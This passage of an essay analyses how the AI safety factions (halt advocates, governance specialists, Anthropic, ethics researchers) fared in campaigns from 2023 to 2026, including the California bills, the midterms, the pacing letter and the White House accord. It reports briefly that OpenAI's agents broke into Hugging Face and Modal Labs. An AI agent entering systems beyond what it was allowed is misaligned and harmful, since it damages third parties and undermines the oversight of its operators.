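Unlike most of the radicals in these studies, halt advocates pursue their radical aim mainly through books, open letters and peaceful protests. They most resemble the group in the experiments with radical aims and peaceful tactics. Support for the moderates was slightly higher when they were presented alongside that group than alongside one with moderate aims and tactics, but the differences, 0.22 points out of 7 and 1.8 out of 100, are small enough to be due to chance. Halt advocates who expect their demand alone to make audits look reasonable to the public are therefore relying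 on the part of the theory that the experiments supported least.

A demand for a complete ban may still affect negotiations, even if it never changes the public's opinion of audits, because an executive who fears a ban has a reason to accept an audit instead. Haines's account of officials who preferred to bargain with moderates is consistent with this effect, which the experiments did not test. However, the threat has to be credible, and a few hundred protesters may be too few to make it so.

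A weak radical flank could help a movement. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on movements as different as Hamas and New York Radical Women, argues that weak radical groups make the centre look moderate, while strong ones damage the movement's credibility and muddle its message. Advocates of halting AI development are weak in money and numbers but stronger in fame, because journalists writing about the danger of AI often begin with Yudkowsky.

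None of this would justify violence. Apart from the moral objection, the experiments compared people's opinions a few minutes after they had read about two fictional groups, a set-up that Simpson and colleagues admit favoured a contrast between them. The experiments also left out opponents, who can try to convince the public that the moderates and the radicals are the same people. The campaign to make Amodei the face of "doomerism" is one such attempt. If it succeeds, anything frightening that a halt advocate does could also count against Anthropic and the governance specialists.

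Moderates who fear being grouped with the radicals can distance themselves from them, as Amodei does when he rejects the word "doomer". Simpson and colleagues expect such distancing to strengthen the contrast between the two groups. Public criticism of Anthropic by halt advocates might have the same effect, since groups that are attacking each other are hard to portray as one. Some of the quarrels that look wasteful would then help the moderates, though they would also make it harder for the two sides to learn from each other.

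Faunalytics' *What Makes A Successful Protest Movement?*, a summary of research on protest, reports limited evidence that either a unified message or a radical flank helps a movement succeed. It recommends nonviolence and larger protests instead.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

AI ethics researchers accuse the safety community of drawing attention away from people AI already harms. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made the same complaint and urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. If the charge is true, the two communities are competing for limited public attention, and an alliance between them would be difficult.

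*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Some participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter.

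The frightening headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group, participants considered these harms more likely than a catastrophe and about as serious if they happened.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably due to chance or to how the questions were asked.

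These experiments are good evidence that readers can worry about two things at once, but weaker evidence about institutions. A parliament has time for only a few bills, a newspaper has one front page, and a foundation that gives a million dollars to alignment research can't give the same million to a group that studies biased sentencing software. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions immediately after people read a few headlines, so their results don't rule out this kind of distraction. Ethics researchers who want to argue that it happens should look for evidence in budgets and legislative calendars, since the public does not seem to be distracted.

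### When a united movement provokes resistance

Everything so far assumes that a movement gains by looking strong. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, questioned this in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, prefers to hire people who share its worries, and tries to keep some research and models from being released.

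Ngo accepts that nobody can achieve much without some power. But he thinks the AI safety community seeks more of it than most advocacy groups, because its members judge actions by their results, feel that time is short and concentrate on persuading elites. Outsiders can't see people's motives, so they watch who gains power and resist. His examples of this resistance are the criticism of billionaire funding, the journalism that treats AI safety as a conspiracy, the question of whose values AI will follow and the rise of accelerationists who campaign for open-source AI.

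He recommends work that earns legitimacy, such as informing the public and designing safeguards against concentrated power. He also wants the community to care less about whether decision-makers already share its fears and more about whether they are competent, since competent people will respond sensibly as the danger becomes clearer. Above all, he warns against believing you must personally ensure a good outcome. People who believe this try to control others, provoke a backlash, become more worried and then seek even more control.

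Some of the hostility on Ngo's list has other explanations. Investors in open-source AI had commercial reasons to oppose regulation, however modestly its advocates behaved. A critic also noted that Ngo's employer was seeking enormous power and would probably benefit if the safety community had less influence. Ngo had partly anticipated this, writing that the public already expects companies to seek power. A later reviewer rated the post worthless for strategy, arguing that AI safety would become a partisan issue in America anyway as more voters noticed it. On that view, more modest behavior would not have prevented the backlash, and the movement has to choose between attention and consensus.

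If people resist concentrated power, as Ngo argues, a single organisation with one funder and one list of demands would alarm them more than a dozen groups that disagree. But division reduces this alarm only if outsiders can see that the groups are separate, and members of the community dispute whether they are.

One commenter insisted that MIRI and Lightcone, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, do not belong to the same power base as the groups around Open Philanthropy. Lightcone could not receive Open Philanthropy's money because the foundation's donors had ruled out grants to organisations that build the rationalist community. The commenter also admitted trying to get the effective altruism community to shut down or disappear.

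Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian telling a Muslim neighbour that Episcopalians and Baptists have nothing to do with each other. The differences are real but look much larger from inside. He proposed judging how close the groups are by how fiercely they fight and how many policies they share. He thought the safety factions were far gentler with one another than any of them were with accelerationists or AI ethics researchers, and that most of them supported research into how AI systems work, efforts to warn policymakers and some form of legislation. The commenter replied that Ngo was probably underestimating the hostility, and at least one reader of the exchange became less inclined to group Lightcone with the rest.

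AI safety can reasonably be seen as one movement or as several factions, depending on the observer's purpose. A funder choosing between Lightcone and its rivals needs to know how they differ. A senator who has never heard of any of them will probably judge them by what they have in common, and so will an accelerationist looking for a conspiracy. The factions may therefore attract the suspicion people feel towards a powerful bloc without being able to act together.

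## What the factions achieved together and apart, 2023 to 2026

The AI safety community's own campaigns give more direct evidence of how division harms it than experiments or the history of other movements do. However, there have been few campaigns, and several things usually changed at once. The first demanding test came in California in 2024, since the open letters of 2023 did not put a bill before any legislature.

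| Campaign | Who joined | What they wanted | What happened | Did unity or division decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Governance specialists, halt advocates, many lab researchers, Anthropic with reservations | Safety plans, audits and liability for the largest models | The governor vetoed it | Probably not |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Much the same groups, with Anthropic's full support | Published safety plans and incident reports | It became law | Perhaps a little |
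| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | All three inner factions, AI ethics researchers, state officials, the populist right | No ban | The Senate removed it | Quite possibly |
| Elections, November 2026 | Governance specialists and Anthropic against accelerationists | Seats for sympathetic candidates | Critics of the industry did well | Probably not |
| Slowdown calls, July to September 2026 | Lab researchers and the heads of several rival companies | The means to slow AI down | The president refused | No, since broad agreement was not enough |
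| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies and the president | Internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary promises | Broad agreement probably made it weaker |

### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. If a company broke these rules and its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, the state could have sued.

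The factions were fairly united behind the bill. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, PauseAI campaigned for it, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Anthropic was the least certain ally. It asked Wiener to weaken the state's power to intervene before harm occurred, got much of what it wanted, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

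OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The legislature passed it anyway, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size, regardless of whether anyone was using them for something risky. A more supportive letter from Anthropic might have helped, but it would have had to outweigh opposition from the state's largest industry and part of the governor's own party.

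After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of academics that included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. He left out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

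SB 53 required less of companies than the failed bill, Governor Newsom had helped to shape it, and Anthropic supported it without reservations. The narrower requirements best explain its success, because Wiener had removed the parts that the companies fought hardest. The failed bill may also have made SB 53 look moderate, much as a radical group can help a moderate one, but Newsom's panel is a simpler explanation. The concessions were large, since SB 53 lets the public see what a company has promised but does not require the promise to be adequate.

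### The ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Opponents of the ban included Anthropic's chief executive, safety campaigners, the AI Now Institute, 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child protection groups, country musicians worried about imitations of their voices, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

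These opponents had little in common, and many would have disagreed about what a state AI law should contain, but they only had to agree that Congress should not forbid such laws. This is the clearest case in which a wide coalition made a difference, since Republican governors could influence Republican senators who would not have listened to a safety researcher. However, the coalition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's chief advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed hours before the vote.

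The victory was also incomplete, because the coalition that had stopped Congress had less influence over the president. After another attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws failed, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force.

### Two networks and one election

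Leading the Future launched in August 2025, weeks after the Senate vote. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its method was to reward friendly candidates and punish lawmakers who push state rules (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to support stronger safeguards.

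Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that nobody spend the money on elections, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own, as Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports. The condition probably matters less than it seems, because a gift for one purpose can free other money for another. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

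| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, a New York state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, his state's law on advanced AI. He ran for Congress and lost the Democratic primary in June, although his supporters at Public First outspent Leading the Future, which opposed him, by almost two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future an obvious ally.

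Bores's defeat also mobilised safety advocates and cost the network money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after his employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give again. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan reports.

Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent, but the comparison is unfair because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The industry's largest late gamble was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

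Donors also cannot rely on the winners they backed to support their positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules. One of its main beneficiaries in Congress, the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams, wants federal guardrails.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although seven of its 17 candidates lost. In the closest races, most Republicans lost whichever network had backed them, so the national swing seems to have mattered more than either side's money. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of their victories to opposition to AI data centres. Public First's money was more likely to have mattered in close primaries, such as the one Valerie Foushee won in North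 Carolina with $1.6 million of its support.

Voters had turned against the industry. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds said AI will do society more harm than good, and local voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes winning candidates in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who campaigned on the same unease. A few went further, including Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who spoke of the risk of extinction in his victory speech.

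Data centres, jobs and the power of rich men are closer to the concerns of AI ethics researchers than to those of the safety factions. Much of the anger that helped safety advocates in November came from people who had probably never heard of them. These voters wouldn't necessarily support a halt either, since someone can object to a data centre next door and still use a chatbot every day.

Wiener, who will fill the seat Pelosi is leaving, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, will now take their experience to Washington. They will find it harder to pass a law there than to block one. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the president could still veto it. These obstacles, which helped the defenders of state laws in 2025, now help the accelerationists.

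### The slowdown calls

By the time of the election, the AI companies had asked for the means to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that people should be able to slow or pause risky AI work, as Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. That month Trump issued an order on the most advanced models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face and said that its agents had also entered a second company, Modal Labs.

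A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had more than 1,300 signatures within days.

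The signers came from nearly a dozen companies. Metz and Ghaffary list Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), and Google said only that it was committed to safe development.

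So many people could sign the letter because it asked for little right away. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that it requested preparations for a slowdown and left open whether to have one. It avoided the history attached to "pause" and "shutdown" by using a new word, "pacing", and did not spell out the danger of extinction. Researchers could therefore sign whether they thought the risk was small or enormous. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, wrote that he had signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Each signer learned that a thousand colleagues at rival companies had the same worry, which they could not have learned from private conversations.

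Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. He committed Anthropic to the first of these unilaterally, and Altman promised to match it. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis supported the essay but said the details needed work, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed "deliberate pacing". Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were less enthusiastic.

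That month Bannon, a nationalist, appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, at a Washington conference called the Pro-Human Assembly. Their joint appearance made the opposition to the AI companies look very broad, but they wanted different policies. McQue reports that Sanders asked for an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and no American AI technology for China. They could campaign together against the companies but could hardly write a foreign policy together, because Sanders wants to negotiate with China and Bannon wants to isolate it.

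Trump rejected the executives' request within two days of Amodei's essay. During a call with Jensen Huang of Nvidia at a conference, he suggested he was unwilling to intervene, according to The New York Times. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hasty rules could give China an advantage, though the Senate's Republican leader was helping to write a bill on the riskiest models. At the end of the month, Trump promised he would "never stifle" the technology.

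### An accord without penalties

On 29 September, the day he made that promise, Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Huang and Musk. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee at each company review the findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord says it may make sense to make the steps law "over time".

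MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that a company faces no consequence for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding".

Neither the employees nor Amodei got what they had asked for. The accord provides no way for companies to coordinate their pace and no role for other countries. The promised auditors come closest to Amodei's embedded evaluators, but companies can manage a visiting auditor much more easily than one who works in the building. The closest thing to international cooperation was a separate agreement a few days earlier between the United States and China to set up a channel for AI incidents. Even then Trump said he had not wanted to do anything with China, "because we're leading".

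The need for agreement seems to have weakened the accord. Huang had said that no company should be asking the government for more regulation, and Amodei had been asking for it for years. A text that both men could sign was unlikely to commit either to much, and the president would not have signed one that called for a slowdown.

The main follow-up came on 3 December, when officials met the signatories and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date. The dates make it easier for outsiders to see whether a company has kept its promise, though the companies still set the standards.

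### How the factions judged these steps

Halt advocates had the most reason to be disappointed. In October 2025 they had asked for a prohibition on superintelligence, but neither the employees' letter nor the accord included one. David Krueger, for example, still wanted an indefinite moratorium. Some people who were nearly as worried judged the letter by what it made possible. thezvi would have been more explicit about extinction, but he called the letter "a fully correct position on the merits" and said it had noticeably raised his hopes of survival.

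Governance specialists mostly welcomed the idea of audits but disliked that they were voluntary. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard center on the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race could reduce the harm. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor in Sydney, told the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor in California, was more positive and thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation.

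In November, Desai (2026) asked in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors and described a "giant loophole" in the deal. Her company sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the question is a good one, because an auditor who depends on a few very large clients has a reason not to upset them.

AI ethics researchers were harder to classify. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind, known for her work on the social harms of language models, signed the employees' letter, although it was almost entirely about superintelligence, which many in her field regard as a distraction. In her comment she objected to a mindless race without assurances on "governance, safety or the technology serving the public interest". This is similar to Bristow and colleagues' 2023 finding that the two communities can support the same rule for different reasons.

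Accelerationists approved of the president's refusal and disliked the demand. David Sacks replied to Amodei that the AI labs set the technological frontier themselves, which implies that they can slow it whenever they like. He has a point, because no law forces Anthropic to train a larger model. But the employees had already said that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they wanted a tool that would apply to all of them at once.

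### Rules that shut out rivals

Accelerationists also suspect the motives behind these proposals. The Standard reports that they accuse "doomers" of being a front for companies that want to use regulation to crush competitors. Economists call this tactic regulatory capture.

Dossier published the accusation at length. Its author divides people worried about AI into an ideological camp that wants to stop it and a corporate camp, led by Anthropic, that wants to manage it. In the author's view, the two disagree about whether to stop AI but agree that people like themselves should be in charge. The author argues that once a small circle can decide what counts as safe, it can exclude open-source developers and newcomers until the government depends on its models as infrastructure. The author cites as a precedent the safety teams at social media companies, which started with misinformation and,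 on this account, ended up censoring.

The author concedes that most people who worry about AI are sincere. This strengthens the argument, because a rule can protect large companies whatever its supporters intended. But the article doesn't name any AI rule that has had this effect.

Supporters of regulation can point to the texts of the bills in reply. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the main duties in SB 53 fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so small start-ups are largely exempt. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which suggests they did not expect it to protect them. Anthropic also says it has never advocated a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. According to Willison (2026), it published that statement after its name was missing from a July letter defending such models.

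This answers the broad charge better than the narrower one that a rule could favour Anthropic over its large rivals if Anthropic already does most of what the rule requires. In the same statement, Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. Such a crackdown would protect the leading companies' investments, whatever it did for safety. An agreement to slow frontier development would give the leaders' competitors time to catch up if it bound only the leaders, but could keep them ahead if it bound everyone.

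Companies can also capture a regulator by keeping the rules weak, which is what Weatherall fears from the accord. Its signatories write their own standards, choose their own auditors and report to their own boards. Leading the Future's donors would profit from light national rules, just as Anthropic might profit from strict ones. Since every side has money at stake, asking who profits from a rule is less useful than asking who is exempt from it and who decides whether a company has complied.

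### Why opinion moved in 2026

Altman's change of mind is the best evidence that the incidents mattered. In 2025 he had described AI progress as gradual and manageable. He later called the break-in at Hugging Face the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and said the world might have to pace AI to give society time to harden its defences. An executive whose product has just attacked another company has reasons to sound concerned, but OpenAI also made a sacrifice by pausing some of its own training.

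The timing fits too. The employees' letter appeared seven days after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI and Anthropic then had further incidents before Amodei published his essay. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack.

However, the shift had begun earlier. Anthropic had asked for the option of a pause in June, and Trump's order on advanced models also came before the break-in. The employees' letter is about the automation of AI research and doesn't mention Hugging Face. OpenAI's endorsement, which thezvi reprints, is also based on how fast AI development may accelerate. The researchers could see this acceleration in their daily work. The incidents probably persuaded some people, including Altman, and gave others a good moment to say what they already believed.

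Data centres also contributed to public concern about AI. A Marist poll found that 65 percent of registered voters opposed having one built in their area. Concern about AI had grown all year, during both the building boom and the hacks, and the exit polls can't separate the effects of the two. In a survey cited by Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" crucial or a major factor in their decision, but the question combined the two.

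The arrangement of the factions can't explain the change, because the factions stayed almost the same. In October 2025 the heads of the leading American companies all declined to sign the superintelligence statement. Nine months later, the same factions had much the same funders and the same quarrels, but Amodei and more than a thousand employees signed a letter about slowing down. New events had occurred by then, and the letter made a far milder request. Nobody offered the employees the 2025 text again after the break-in, so it is impossible to say how much the events and the milder request each contributed.

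The factions may still have influenced how people responded to events. A movement made up only of outside campaigners could not have written a letter from company employees. Years of demands for a halt may have made "pacing" sound moderate to an executive. Governance specialists had long been proposing outside audits, so the idea was available when the White House wanted something to sign. A more uniform community would have had fewer such people and proposals ready, though this is a guess.

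In each of these cases, the outcome seems to have depended more on who had the power to refuse than on how united those asking were. Newsom rejected a bill that most of the community supported and signed a weaker one. The Senate removed the ban on state laws after its compromise failed. Trump turned down a request backed by the heads of several rival AI companies, when most voters already thought AI would do more harm than good. Even if the factions had settled all their differences by September 2026, they would still have needed his signature, and he had told them he believed America was winning.
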